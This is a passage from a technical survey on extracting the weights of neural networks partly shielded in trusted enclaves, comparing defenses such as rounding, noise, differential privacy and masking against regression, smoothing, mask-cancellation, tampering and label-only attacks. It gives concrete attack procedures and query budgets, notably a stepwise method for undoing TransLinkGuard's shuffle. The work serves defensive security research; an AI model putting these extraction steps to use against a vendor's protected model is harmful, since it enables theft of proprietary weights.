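The size of the noise can explain this. If the noise had stayed at 1, then 200 repeats would have reduced it to 0.07. In a separate test with constant noise, the copy lost only about one percentage point at a noise level of 0.05. But by the formula, the noise reaches 32 at 50% coverage, and 226 queries can touch up to 75% of the 300 communities. Starting from 32, the noise falls to 2.2 after 200 repeats and 0.7 after 2,000. Repeats don't increase the noise, because they touch no new communities, but 2,000 of them take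 about 450,000 queries.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, fixed the total number of queries instead. They add Gaussian noise to a network's internal activations, mainly so that a vendor can prove that a suspect network is a copy. To test whether averaging would defeat the noise, they let the attacker repeat each query m times but divided the number of distinct inputs by m. The copy's accuracy was 73.03% with no repeats, 51.25% with two queries per input and 17.20% with ten.

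Shen and colleagues conclude that averaging is impractical for an attacker, but their result supports a narrower claim, that repeating queries is a poor use of a limited budget. They did not hold the number of distinct inputs constant, so attackers who repeated queries could have done worse entirely because their training examples were less varied. The result also does not show that noise prevents copying, since the attacker who never repeated a query did best.

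Repeating inputs instead of trying new ones barely weakens a regression attack, because a linear neuron with 512 inputs has only 513 unknowns. Once the attacker's queries cover every direction, the only remaining error comes from noise, and any further query reduces it. A model trained to copy the original has a second source of error, because it may behave differently from the original on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Repeats don't reduce this error, but new inputs do, and they also average the noise, since training fits one smooth function through many nearby examples.

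### Undoing the perturbation

In a smoothing attack, the attacker sends several altered versions of each picture and averages the answers, without ever repeating an input. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other attacks on watermarks, which are errors that a vendor plants so that a copy will inherit them and can be identified. Watermarks have a different purpose from noise, but the experiments show which planted errors an attacker can remove.

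The DAWN watermark returns the wrong label for a small secret set of queries, much like noise that is fixed for each input and usually zero. EWE and MEA-Defender train the watermark into the network. Neural Honeytrace needs no retraining and changes an answer more the closer the input is to secret marker pictures. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The mark rate is the share of marked test pictures on which the copy gave the planted answer.

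| Watermark | Plain copying: accuracy; mark rate | Smoothing: accuracy; mark rate | D-DAE: accuracy; mark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 85.44%; 49.11% | 85.06%; 6.45% | 85.91%; 46.78% |
| EWE | 88.71%; 39.90% | 87.47%; 2.10% | 88.13%; 27.20% |
| MEA-Defender | 88.15%; 61.80% | 87.66%; 15.60% | 87.99%; 56.80% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 83.23%; 65.00% | 83.78%; 68.80% | 61.08%; 77.40% |

Smoothing over altered versions of a picture nearly erased DAWN's watermark with almost no harm to the copied model, because most of those versions fall outside the secret set. An enclave whose noise is fixed by the input has the same weakness.

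D-DAE learns to recognize which defense a service is using, then trains a second model to restore the clean outputs. It weakened EWE's mark but left DAWN's almost intact. Against Neural Honeytrace, it lowered the copy's accuracy by 22 points. Another learned method, p-Bayes, estimates the likely clean output from the altered one. Against Neural Honeytrace, its copy reached 85.81% accuracy, higher than plain copying, and the mark rate fell to 53.20%.

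Neural Honeytrace survived smoothing because altered versions of a picture are about equally close to the secret markers, so they get nearly the same error. Designers could make boundary noise vary gradually with the input in the same way. But an error that averaging can't remove is in effect part of the function the enclave computes. The vendor's customers get that error too, so a copy that inherits it works as well as the product they use.

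### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that often comes with added noise. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighboring inputs D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, not a step length, and a smaller ε makes two neighboring inputs harder to tell apart. The usual way to achieve (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a vector is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε, where Δ₂ is the largest distance between the results for two neighboring inputs.

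A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a neighbor. In training, neighbors are usually two datasets that differ in one example, so the guarantee hides whether a particular person's photograph was in the training data. It doesn't hide the weights, which the network learned from all the examples together.

CREDIT defines neighbors as two inputs to the network. The noise limits how much the released activations reveal about which input produced them, and Shen and colleagues use that limit to set their threshold for identifying copies. At an enclave boundary, the owner already knows the input because they chose it.

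Yan and colleagues describe a defense that randomizes the labels of two-class models near the boundary between the classes. With a privacy budget of ε = 1 per answer, it flips 16% of those labels. An attacker who repeats each query 17 times and takes the majority label gets the wrong one for only about one query in 2,000. The privacy guarantee still holds for each answer, but the guarantee for all the answers together weakens with every repeat.

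A designer could define neighbors as two possible sets of weights. In the 512-input example, two candidate neurons whose weight vectors differ by 1% typically have outputs that differ by 0.01, well below the noise of 0.5. But after n queries, the evidence separating them grows to 0.01√n/0.5 standard deviations, which is 1 after 2,500 queries and 4 after 40,000. Estimating all the weights from scratch takes about 512 times 2,500 queries, which again gives 1.3 million.

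Yan and colleagues reduce the budget for each answer as their estimate of the leaked information grows, so the noise increases with use. Their scheme stops answering once the budget runs out. The enclave would have to add noise of size 10, ten times the spread of the outputs, to keep the two candidate neurons within one standard deviation of each other over a million queries.

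## What rounding and noise cost in accuracy

Rounding and noise protect a hidden layer by making its released values slightly wrong, and the product then has to run on those values. This leads to an argument against both defenses:

1. The open layers compute on whatever the enclave releases, including the error.
2. The error must therefore be small enough for a single inference to give a good answer.
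3. An attacker can combine many inferences.
4. So an attacker with enough queries can average away any error that the product tolerates.

For the 512-input linear layer, the error in the recovered weights shrinks toward zero as the attacker collects more input-output pairs. The vendor can raise s, the typical error in each released output, but the product stops working if s is too large.

With 1,025 pairs, the stolen layer's outputs are off by about s, which is the error the open layers already tolerate. So an attacker who only wants a working copy needs roughly 1,025 pairs at any level of independent noise the open layers can tolerate. Recovering the weights to within 1% takes more pairs, and the number depends on how much error real networks tolerate.

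### Accuracy at 8, 6 and 4 bits

The best measurements come from engineers who round activations to save memory and time. *ResCom* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of the language model Llama-3-8B at 4 bits and changed only the precision of the activations entering its linear layers.

| Activation precision | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (no activation rounding) | 6.499 | |
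| 8 bits | 6.503 | 0.06% |
| 6 bits | 6.552 | 0.8% |
| 4 bits | 7.708 | 18.6% |

In five other language models, going from 8 to 4 bits raised perplexity by between 4.8% and 19.7%. Perplexity can understate the loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 4-bit Llama-3-8B answered 23.96% correctly and the full-precision model 47.69%, although some of that drop comes from the 4-bit model's weights.

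The image results come from vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The networks are tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the methods round the weights as well as the activations. *TR-PTQ* (2026) lists results for six of these networks under SOLE, an 8-bit method that lowered their accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. DeiT-B, for example, fell from 81.85% to 81.12%. In *AIQViT* (2025), DeiT-B kept 81.40% at 6 bits, and *Mix-QViT* (2025) reports 6-bit losses of 0.17% and 0.09%. At these precisions, the choice of method affects accuracy at least as much as the number of bits.

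At 4 bits, accuracy varies widely between methods. In *StableQAT* (2026), which trains the network with rounding in place, the accuracy of the small network DeiT-T fell from 73.8% to 73.08%. APQ-ViT, which rounds a finished network, left DeiT-T at 47.94% in the *AIQViT* comparison. Training with rounding still gave DeiT-T 69.80% at 3 bits, but only 56.31% at 2. *APHQ-ViT* (2025) found that methods that only calibrate the rounding, without this training, often scored around 0.1% at 3 bits, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

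A vendor who can retrain an image network can therefore afford 4-bit activations. For a language model, 4 bits is a real sacrifice.

### Outlier activations

Language models lose more accuracy at 4 bits because a few entries in their activation vectors are far larger than the rest. Evenly spaced rounding has to cover the whole range, so one very large value widens the step for every entry.

If one entry reaches 100 while the others are around 1, rounding to 4 bits between −100 and 100 gives a step of 12.5, so every ordinary value becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is 0.78, and the ordinary values are kept only coarsely. Without the outlier, a range of −8 to 8 would give a 4-bit step of 1.

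Yang and colleagues found that rounding weights and activations directly to 4 bits, without any countermeasure, raised the perplexity of Mistral-7B from 5.5 to about 5,770. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 59.66% to 24.43%, about the level of guessing. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes a "near-total collapse" when Qwen3-8B's activations are rounded to evenly spaced 4-bit integers. The error also tends to be larger in layers with larger outliers. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found that, apart from a few layers, a layer's rounding error had a correlation above 0.97 with the variance of its channel magnitudes, where a channel is one position in the activation vector.

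The outliers stay in the same channels from one token to the next, so *OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can find those channels in advance and handle them separately. It falls back to an 8-bit format where the outliers cluster less. This kept the average accuracy loss to 2.19 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.12 for Qwen3-30B. *OCGQuant* (2026) shows similar persistent channels in the Llama3 and Qwen3 families, but their severity varies considerably between families.

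At an enclave boundary, this remedy can expose weights. Each output channel of a hidden linear layer belongs to one neuron, and regression solves for each neuron separately. If the enclave releases an outlier channel at full precision, an attacker can recover that neuron's weights from 513 input-output pairs. Using a single coarse rounding step for all channels doesn't protect the neuron much either. When its outputs are about 100 in size, even a step of 12.5 causes only a small relative error, and the attacker can recover its weights to within 1% from about 7,200 pairs.

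A vendor who trains the model from scratch may be able to avoid the outliers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) describes a training scheme whose models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had no outliers in their block inputs, while conventionally trained models had them at every size. *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, describes BitNet a4.8, which trains first with 8-bit activations and then with 4-bit ones, but still keeps some intermediate values at 8 bits.

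### Accuracy under Gaussian noise

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, add noise to a language model's internal state to check its answers rather than to protect its weights. They run the model several times with different noise and trust an answer more when the runs agree. To choose a noise level, they measured the accuracy of five models while raising the noise from zero to 50 times the size of the state. Accuracy held steady at first, then dropped steeply and leveled off near random guessing. With noise at 20% of the state's size, accuracy was within 2–5% of its level without noise.

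With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a single run at 20% noise scored 72.0%, compared with 71.0% without noise. On about 1,000 questions, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The setup also differs from an enclave boundary because Jerge and Evans add noise to the final hidden state and feed that state back into the model as its next input. In the 512-input example, 20% noise means s = 0.2, and the attacker needs about 205,000 pairs for a 1% weight error.

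The same experiment suggests that a majority vote could let an enclave add more noise with little loss of accuracy. With five runs and a majority vote, accuracy was 77.8% with noise at 50% of the state's size, almost the same as the 78.2% at 20%. The attacker could then need 1.3 million noisy readings. But each answer would expose five readings, so the attacker would need about 256,000 answers instead of 205,000, a 25% increase for five times the computation.

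*What Does the Server See?* (2026) tests noise at a single split in the middle of a language model, where the user runs the first five blocks and a server runs the rest. The noise is meant to hide the user's prompt from the server, which already has the weights. At a noise intensity of 0.1, 94.5% of the tokens the server reconstructed from Qwen3-0.6B's activations were correct, even though it saw each prompt only once. At an intensity of 1, that share fell to 3.6%, but the model's accuracy also collapsed. These intensities are absolute, so they can't be converted into the units of the 512-input example without the size of the activations.

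The image papers above test rounding but do not add Gaussian noise to an internal layer, so rounding error gives only a rough idea of how much noise an image network might tolerate. In the 512-input example, 4-bit rounding produces an error of 0.29, and DeiT-T lost only 0.7 points at 4 bits after training with the rounding in place. It is unclear whether DeiT-T would handle random noise of that size equally well.

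### When the enclave corrects part of the error

The argument assumes that the open layers have only the released value. Yang and colleagues describe a correction that could weaken this assumption, though they designed it to improve compressed models, not to protect weights.

When the enclave releases Q(z), a rounded version of a hidden layer's output z, the remainder d = z − Q(z) stays inside. The next layer, with weights W, then computes WQ(z) instead of Wz, so its output is missing Wd. *ResCom* approximates Wd as UVd plus a constant, where the matrix V reduces d to 32 numbers and U expands them to the size of the output. On Llama-3-8B with 4-bit activations, this reduced perplexity from 7.708 to 7.147, removing about 46% of the increase caused by activation rounding. A correction of the same size that used only Q(z) raised perplexity to 8.327, so the error can't easily be corrected outside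 the enclave, where d isn't available.

The correction still has to reach the open layers. If the enclave releases it, the attacker gains new equations. For a hidden linear layer z = Ax + b, the released correction is

c = UVd = (UVA)x − (UV)Q(z) + a constant.

The attacker knows x, Q(z) and c. Each entry of c depends on 1,025 unknowns and has no rounding error, so in principle 1,025 pairs are enough to recover UVA exactly. UVA holds 32 combinations of the hidden neurons' weights, and *ResCom* picks the ones that most affect the next layer's output.

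The enclave can keep the correction secret by taking back the open layer's result and adding the correction inside. This requires an extra crossing of the enclave boundary and more protected memory. The corrections for Llama-3-8B's attention layers need 52.6 MiB at 16 bits, while the enclave on the HiKey960 board that Sun and colleagues tested had 64 MB in total. A perfect correction requires computing Wd in full, which amounts to running the open layer inside the enclave. Masks avoid most of that work by preparing the correction in advance.

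### Several boundaries, few queries and related errors

Errors build up when values cross the boundary many times. If each of k crossings adds an independent error of size s, and the layers between them neither amplify nor dampen it, the total error is about s√k. The vendor therefore has to make each error smaller to keep the product working, which makes the weights easier to recover. To hold the total at 0.2 over 100 crossings, each error can be at most 0.02, and an attacker can then recover one 512-input layer to within 1% with about 2,600 pairs.

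Values can be rounded much more coarsely when they cross the boundary only once. In *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures sends its intermediate features across one split, and the best method reduces them to 1 bit each. The overall score fell only from 53.9 to 51.3, but the score on reading text in pictures fell from 45.0 to 38.4.

The argument also depends on having enough queries. An enclave could limit them, but it would have to count tokens as well as calls, because one query can supply many input-output pairs. The feed-forward layers of a language model process each token separately, so a 1,000-token text gives 1,000 pairs for one of those layers, though real activations are partly redundant.

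Finally, averaging removes only errors that are unrelated to the input. If the enclave instead added an error that changes smoothly and predictably with x, such as Lx for a small secret table L, regression would recover A + L, and more queries would never remove L. With an error of 20%, the recovered weights would stay 20% away from the originals. The copy would still be as useful as the product, because the product would also be running on A + L.

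### The trade-off for the 512-input layer

The pair counts in this table are calculations for a single hidden linear layer with random inputs and outputs of typical size 1. The accuracy figures are measurements on other networks, most of which round every layer. The rounding rows from 8 to 2 bits assume a range of −8 to 8.

| Defense setting | Accuracy cost (measured) | Pairs for 1% weight error (calculated) |
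|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | Llama-3-8B: perplexity up 0.06%; six image networks: 0.6 to 1.2 points | 2,200 |
| 6-bit rounding | Llama-3-8B: perplexity up 0.8%; DeiT-B: 0.4 points | 27,000 |
| 4-bit rounding | Llama-3-8B: perplexity up 18.6%; DeiT-T, trained for it: 0.7 points | 430,000 |
| 3-bit rounding | DeiT-T, trained for it: 4.0 points | 1.7 million |
| 2-bit rounding | DeiT-T, trained for it: 17.5 points | 15 million |
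| 1 bit, the sign only | Picture-question model with one split: overall score down 4.8% | 2.9 million |
| Gaussian noise, 20% of output size | Five language models: 2–5% | 205,000 |
| Gaussian noise, 50% of output size | No single-run figure | 1.3 million |

The counts for 1 and 2 bits cover only the direction of each neuron's weights. Rounding to 2 bits hides more than rounding to 1 bit because the 2-bit step is so wide that 95% of outputs round to 0, while a sign always gives some information about the sum. The 1-bit row is the loosest match because the model that answers questions about pictures uses a learned code rather than a plain sign.

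None of these settings both keeps the network accurate and makes regression impractical. At ten queries a second, collecting 430,000 pairs takes about 12 hours, and 2.9 million takes a little over three days. The 15 million pairs for 2-bit rounding take about 17 days, but DeiT-T lost nearly a quarter of its accuracy at that setting. These counts are for 1% accuracy, and a copy that works about as well as the product needs far fewer pairs.

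The counts may overstate the protection, because engineers often preserve accuracy by narrowing the range, which makes the rounding step smaller. Rounding to 4 bits between −3 and 3 gives a step of 0.375, and the attacker then needs about 60,000 pairs instead of 430,000. But rounding at only one boundary probably allows coarser values than rounding throughout the network. Coarser values would help most when the shielded block hides a nonlinearity, because cryptanalytic extraction is much more sensitive to rounding errors than regression is.

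Chen and colleagues write that most defenses that alter a model's outputs do so at random and significantly degrade the model they protect. Zhao and colleagues write that current theory cannot determine how extractable a model is under different constraints. The accuracy studies here don't answer that question either, because none of them tried to steal the weights of the networks it measured. A direct test would round values or add noise to them at one boundary of a trained network, then compare the network's accuracy with that of a copy an adaptive attacker built from the altered values.

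## Masking noise that the enclave removes

Noise that stays in the released values must be small enough to keep the outputs useful, and an attacker can average small noise away. A mask can be far larger than the activations because the enclave removes its effect before later layers use the result. The enclave adds a secret random vector r to the activations x and sends x + r to the accelerator. The accelerator multiplies this sum by a weight matrix W and returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr. The enclave then subtracts Wr to get Wx.

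### A mask in whole numbers

Suppose the toy network's enclave has the accelerator run layer 3 without revealing the activations (5, 0). The enclave doubles the layer's weights to make them whole numbers, (2, 4) for cat and (1, −2) for dog, and keeps the biases. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters. For example, 103 becomes 2 and −78 becomes 23.

| Step | First value | Second value |
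|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5 | 0 |
| Secret mask | 98 | 40 |
| Masked activations, sent out | 2 | 40 |
| Accelerator's results (cat, dog) | 63 | 23 |
| Mask's effect (cat, dog) | 53 | 18 |
| Difference | 10 | 5 |

Halving the difference and adding the biases, 0 and 1, gives the usual scores of 5 and 3.5.

The enclave picks each mask entry uniformly at random from 0 to 100. The 2 that the owner sees could be an activation of 5 with a mask of 98, or 6 with 97, and every other activation is just as possible. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim et al., 2024) proves that, in general, the masked value is uniformly distributed and independent of the activation. Cryptographers call such a mask a one-time pad.

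Ordinary decimals can't give this guarantee, because a mask can't be drawn evenly from all real numbers. It needs limits, say −1,000 and 1,000, and those limits reveal information about the activation. An owner who repeats one input sees the same activation under many masks, and after about 1,400 repeats the midpoint between the largest and smallest readings is within 1 of the activation. Floating-point arithmetic also loses digits. Near one million, neighboring 32-bit values are 0.0625 apart, so an activation hidden under a mask of that size comes back rounded to the nearest sixteenth.

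Designers therefore multiply weights and activations by a scale factor and round them to fixed-point integers before masking them. The enclave then removes the mask exactly, so only the rounding reduces accuracy.

### Disguising the weights

A fresh mask hides the activations but not the weights W, which the accelerator needs for the multiplication, so the vendor has to disguise W separately. Adding a random matrix R to W would require the enclave to subtract xR afterwards, and computing xR takes as much work as computing xW, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Practical designs therefore use disguises that take less computation, such as shuffling and rescaling.

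Four designs combine masks and disguises differently. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) protects image networks on phones, and *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) protects transformers. SOTER, by Shen and colleagues, uses secret multipliers instead of additive masks. SLIP divides the work between any trusted machine and an untrusted one, so its trusted side need not be an enclave.

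| Design | Weights the accelerator holds | Activations it receives | What the trusted side does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | Kernels rescaled, mixed with random kernels and shuffled | Masked | Subtracts the mask's effect and the random kernels' share, then rescales |
| SOTER | Each offloaded layer times a secret number | Unmasked, sometimes rescaled | Divides out the secret number |
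| TransLinkGuard | Rows shuffled | Shuffled to match; also masked before the second feed-forward layer | Subtracts the mask's effect and shuffles for the next layer |
| SLIP | Matrix without its largest components | Masked | Subtracts the mask's effect and adds the missing components' share |

In TransLinkGuard, the mask keeps the shuffle order secret. The accelerator computes the activations in their true order, and the enclave must return them in the shuffled order that fits the next weights. Without a mask, the owner could compare the two lists and work out the shuffled order.

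SLIP writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and keeps the largest few on the trusted side. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain layers of a single block raised perplexity from about 10 into the thousands. The proof that the protocol leaks nothing more assumes that the remaining matrix is useless to a thief. Refael and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

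The 2024 procedure also exposes the weights of a split layer that stands between two ordinary ones. The trusted side sends unmasked activations to the ordinary layer that follows, so the owner sees the split layer's true input and output and can recover its weights by regression despite the mask. To prevent this, a vendor would have to split at least two layers in a row.

Shuffling and scaling leave the direction of each weight vector unchanged. A fine-tuned network's vectors point in nearly the same directions as those of the public network it came from, so an attacker can match the disguised vectors to the public ones. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues used this similarity to build an attack and proposed ArrowCloak to stop it, but later work broke ArrowCloak too.

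In one of its layers, ShadowNet multiplies each of 64 real kernels by a secret number and adds one of 12 random kernels. The accelerator has to process the random kernels too, so its owner holds all 76 kernels, in shuffled order. Subtracting the right random kernel from a disguised one leaves a multiple of the real kernel. An attacker with the public network could test all 76 × 75 = 5,700 ordered pairs for a difference that points in a similar direction to a public kernel.

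Zhou and colleagues describe Collapse, a general attack on the whole family of disguises. It covers shuffling, scaling, changing a few scattered entries and adding a low-rank matrix. Such a matrix is built from a few patterns, so it hides the weights only in the directions those patterns span. Many designs change their secrets regularly, but this gives the attacker several disguised views of the same weights. Collapse lines up the views, removes the low-rank part, finds the altered entries and finishes with training on under 1% of the task data. Zhou and colleagues also propose two disguises that reduced the performance of stolen copies, on average, to the black-box baseline. They tested these disguises only against the unmodified Collapse and do not claim that the disguises resist every attack.

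### The cost of a fresh mask

The enclave needs Wr for every mask r, and computing it takes as much work as the product the enclave sent out. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu measured this overhead for LLaMA-3 8B, which has 32 layers, on a server with an SGX enclave. The matrix that TransLinkGuard masks takes 224 MB per layer as 32-bit integers, far more than a TrustZone enclave usually holds. Computing Wr for one mask took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. For a 128-token prompt, the first word of the answer arrived after 187 seconds.

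Masks prepared in advance still have to be computed, stored and loaded. ShadowNet uses a new mask for every layer and every inference, and computes the masks' effects beforehand. For MobileNets, a small image network, the masks take about 37 MB per picture, more than twice the network's 17 MB of convolution weights. Loading them accounts for about 200 of the 284 milliseconds that ShadowNet adds. Masks for 1,000 pictures would take about 37 GB.

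A tempting shortcut is to store a small set of K masks, n₁ to n_K, together with their effects. For each query the enclave draws random coefficients and combines the stored vectors:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K, with effect α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W).

With K = 10, the memory per layer falls from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the time from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds. The first word arrives after 3.61 seconds instead of 187.

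### Canceling stored masks

Combinations of K stored masks never leave the K-dimensional space that those masks span. With one stored mask, this is easy to see. Suppose the enclave stores (3, 5, 4) and multiplies it by a new random number for each query. The owner sends in a vector of zeros and reads (21, 35, 28), which reveals the proportions 3 : 5 : 4. Later the enclave masks the activations (5, 0, 2) with (60, 100, 80), and the owner reads (65, 100, 82). The owner then computes

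5 × 65 − 3 × 100 = 25 and 4 × 65 − 3 × 82 = 14.

The unmasked activations give the same two numbers, since 5 × 5 − 3 × 0 = 25 and 4 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 14. The owner therefore has two exact equations for three hidden values, whatever random number the enclave used. Each masked vector in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 entries, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 such combinations unprotected.

Saini, Jiang and Liu use this to undo TransLinkGuard's shuffle:

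1. Send in zeros slightly more than K times. Each reply is a pure mask in shuffled order, and together the replies reveal the whole space of masks.
2. Build a filter that removes anything lying in that space.
3. Send in a vector with a single 1 in the first position and filter the reply. Only the 1 survives, in a pattern that shows where the shuffle moved it. Repeat for every position.

For LLaMA-3 8B, this took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer. At that rate, the 32 layers take a little over three hours, plus some time for a second, smaller shuffle in each. For a 405-billion-parameter model, one layer took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens a second outside the enclave, compared with 18 for the protected version.

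Saini, Jiang and Liu attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard that used stored masks. Li and colleagues, who designed TransLinkGuard, describe its mask as a one-time pad, and the attack doesn't work if each mask is used only once. Saini, Jiang and Liu reply that any practical version for large models must reuse masks to be fast enough.

The size of the masks makes no difference to this attack, whereas averaging takes more repeats when the noise is larger. The success rate jumped from 0% to 100% once the attacker had K independent replies. The flaw is key reuse. A one-time pad is secure only if each pad is used once, but every pad here depends on the same secret stored vectors.

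Drawing each mask from a random subset of the stored vectors only increased the number of queries the attack needed. Storing more vectors slowed the attack proportionally, but a 128 MB enclave has room for at most about 56 per layer. Refusing all-zero inputs would not help much either. The owner can repeat any ordinary input and subtract one reply from another, leaving the difference between two masks, which lies in the same space.

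### Masks that serve only once

Saini, Jiang and Liu suggest that a trusted server could send the enclave batches of single-use masks, along with each mask's effect. The device would then depend on a network connection, which local computing is meant to avoid. They consider the larger problem of providing fresh masks at an acceptable speed unsolved.

Even if the enclave regenerates each mask from a short secret seed and stores only the masks' effects, LLaMA-3 8B needs about 0.5 MB of storage per token, or 0.5 GB for 1,000 tokens. At the speed of the server in the experiment, a device that computed the effects itself while idle would need about 37 minutes for 1,000 tokens.

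*SpliTEE* (2026) describes a "noise bank" of masks and their effects, each of which the enclave uses once. *MirageNet* (2026) also masks intermediate values in the style of a one-time pad and computes the effects in advance. If the bank is kept in ordinary storage, encrypting it doesn't stop the owner from restoring an old copy and making the enclave reuse masks. The enclave also needs a record of used entries that the owner can't roll back.

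### When the accelerator returns false results

Schemes that use fresh masks still assume that the accelerator returns correct results. SLIP's proof applies only when the owner follows the protocol, and Sun and colleagues leave result checking out of ShadowNet.

An owner who alters the accelerator's results can recover hidden sums even under a perfect mask. In the toy network, layer 2's sums are (5, −1). Suppose the accelerator computes them under such a mask, and the owner adds an error to the second result before returning it. Errors below 1 don't change the final scores, because ReLU still outputs zero. Larger errors do, so the hidden sum must be −1. The owner can find this threshold quickly by repeatedly halving the search range. If the owner knows the layer's input, each recovered sum gives one equation for a regression attack on the weights, so the mask doesn't protect them.

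SOTER's enclave does check results, by mixing in test inputs whose answers it already knows. Shen and colleagues report that ten tests catch tampering with 99.9% probability. But the enclave builds the tests by combining ten stored ones. Saini, Jiang and Liu collected two batches of traffic and found the space common to both, which was the space of the tests. An attacker who knows this space can answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) adds randomized checks to SLIP's protocol.

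### Wraparound as a new kind of crease

The integer arithmetic that makes masks secure also gives wrong results when the true value falls outside its range, even though the mask still cancels exactly. In the toy example, remainders above 50 stand for negative numbers. If the first activation rises from 25 to 26 while the second stays at 0, the doubled cat score goes from 50 to 52. The enclave reads 52 as −49, so the cat score drops from 25 to −24.5.

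*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such jumps to recover weights from systems that compute on protected data in fixed-point arithmetic. Wraparound creates a sharp jump even in a network with a smooth activation function, which lacks the creases that the ReLU attacks rely on. The attack recovered every parameter of networks whose layers widen with depth and whose activation functions are smooth and unbounded, using much lower precision than earlier attacks on smooth functions needed.

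They did not attack an enclave, but the same weakness can arise in one that uses masks. The owner would have to push a hidden sum past the limit and see the effect in the block's output, and could then find jumps even in a GELU block.

Unlike key reuse, this flaw is easy to prevent. Saini, Jiang and Liu used the modulus 2³¹ − 1, which can represent sums from about −1.07 billion to 1.07 billion. With 14,336 inputs and 8-bit weights and activations, the largest possible sum is about 231 million, so no sum wraps around. With 12-bit activations it is about 3.7 billion, and an owner who chooses extreme inputs could cause a jump that would never occur in ordinary use. The enclave can prevent this by clipping its inputs to a range in which no sum can overflow.

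## Recovering weights from labels alone

Rounding, noise and masks protect the numbers that leave the enclave. A vendor can also release no numbers at all, only a hard label.

### When a boundary can be label-only

To return only a label, the enclave must run all the remaining layers of the network. In the original division of the toy network, the enclave holds layer 2 and layer 3 runs in the open. Layer 3 multiplies its inputs by weights, so the enclave has to pass it the activations (5, 0) rather than the label "cat". Any shielded block in the middle of a network has to pass on numbers for the same reason. If the vendor moves layer 3 inside as well, the enclave can return only "cat".

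The owner can still choose what enters the last block, so the attacker faces a small network that answers with a label.

Hiding the last layer can take more memory than an enclave has. In the smallest GPT-2, that layer scores 50,257 possible next tokens from 768 activations, which takes 38.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, they fill 154 MB, more than twice the memory of the HiKey960 board's enclave. GPT-2 uses the same weights to turn input tokens into vectors, so the vendor would have to hide that step too.

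A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so learning the 262,656 unknowns of the 512-input layer to 20 bits each would take at least 5.3 million labels, whatever the method.

### Finding the border

Labels show where the answer changes. Suppose the enclave holds only layer 3. The owner sets the second activation to 0 and raises the first, and the label changes from "dog" to "cat" when the first reaches 2. With the first activation at 0, the label changes when the second reaches 1/3. The border between the classes is therefore the line a₁ + 6a₂ = 2. The true difference between the cat and dog scores, 0.5a₁ + 3a₂ − 1, is zero on the same line.

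Repeated halving finds each of these points. With 512 inputs and 40 halvings per input, about 20,000 labels give the difference between two classes' weights, up to scale. With more classes, the owner measures several borders and puts them on a common scale using the fact that the cat–dog and dog–bird differences add up to the cat–bird difference. The overall scale of the scores and anything added equally to all of them stay unknown, but neither affects a label.

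### A hidden layer in two dimensions

Now the enclave holds layers 2 and 3 and accepts any two numbers x₁ and x₂. The owner fixes x₂, varies x₁ and records where the label changes.

| x₂ | Cat becomes dog at x₁ = | Dog becomes cat at x₁ = |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3.333 | −1 |
| −3 | −2.333 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1.333 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The right-hand edge of the dog region moves right by 0.5 for each unit increase in x₂, so it follows the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 2. The line's coefficients, (2, −1), are the first neuron's weights, because only that neuron is active along this edge and its sum alone determines where the scores tie.

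On the lower part of the left-hand edge, only the second neuron is on, and the border follows x₁ − x₂ = 2/3. The coefficients (1, −1) are that neuron's weights with the sign reversed. Higher up, both neurons are on and the border is 2x₁ − 2.5x₂ = 2, whose coefficients combine both neurons' weights. The left-hand edge bends at (−2/3, −4/3), where the first neuron switches, and meets the other edge at (1, 0), where the second neuron switches.

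These three pieces give the owner the whole block. The mixture fits 0.5 × (2, −1) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (−2, 2.5), so the neurons' outgoing weights are in the ratio 1 to 6. The positions of the three lines then give the biases, 0 and 1, and the constant −1. If the owner gets a neuron's sign wrong, the equations produce a neuron that is off on the piece where it has to be on, so the owner can detect the mistake. The copy gives the same label as the original on every input.

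An enclave that rejected negative inputs would stop this attack, because the toy network outputs "cat" for every permitted input except (1, 0), where there is a tie. But a useful classifier gives different labels to ordinary inputs, so some of its borders must lie among the inputs the enclave permits.

### The first label-only extraction

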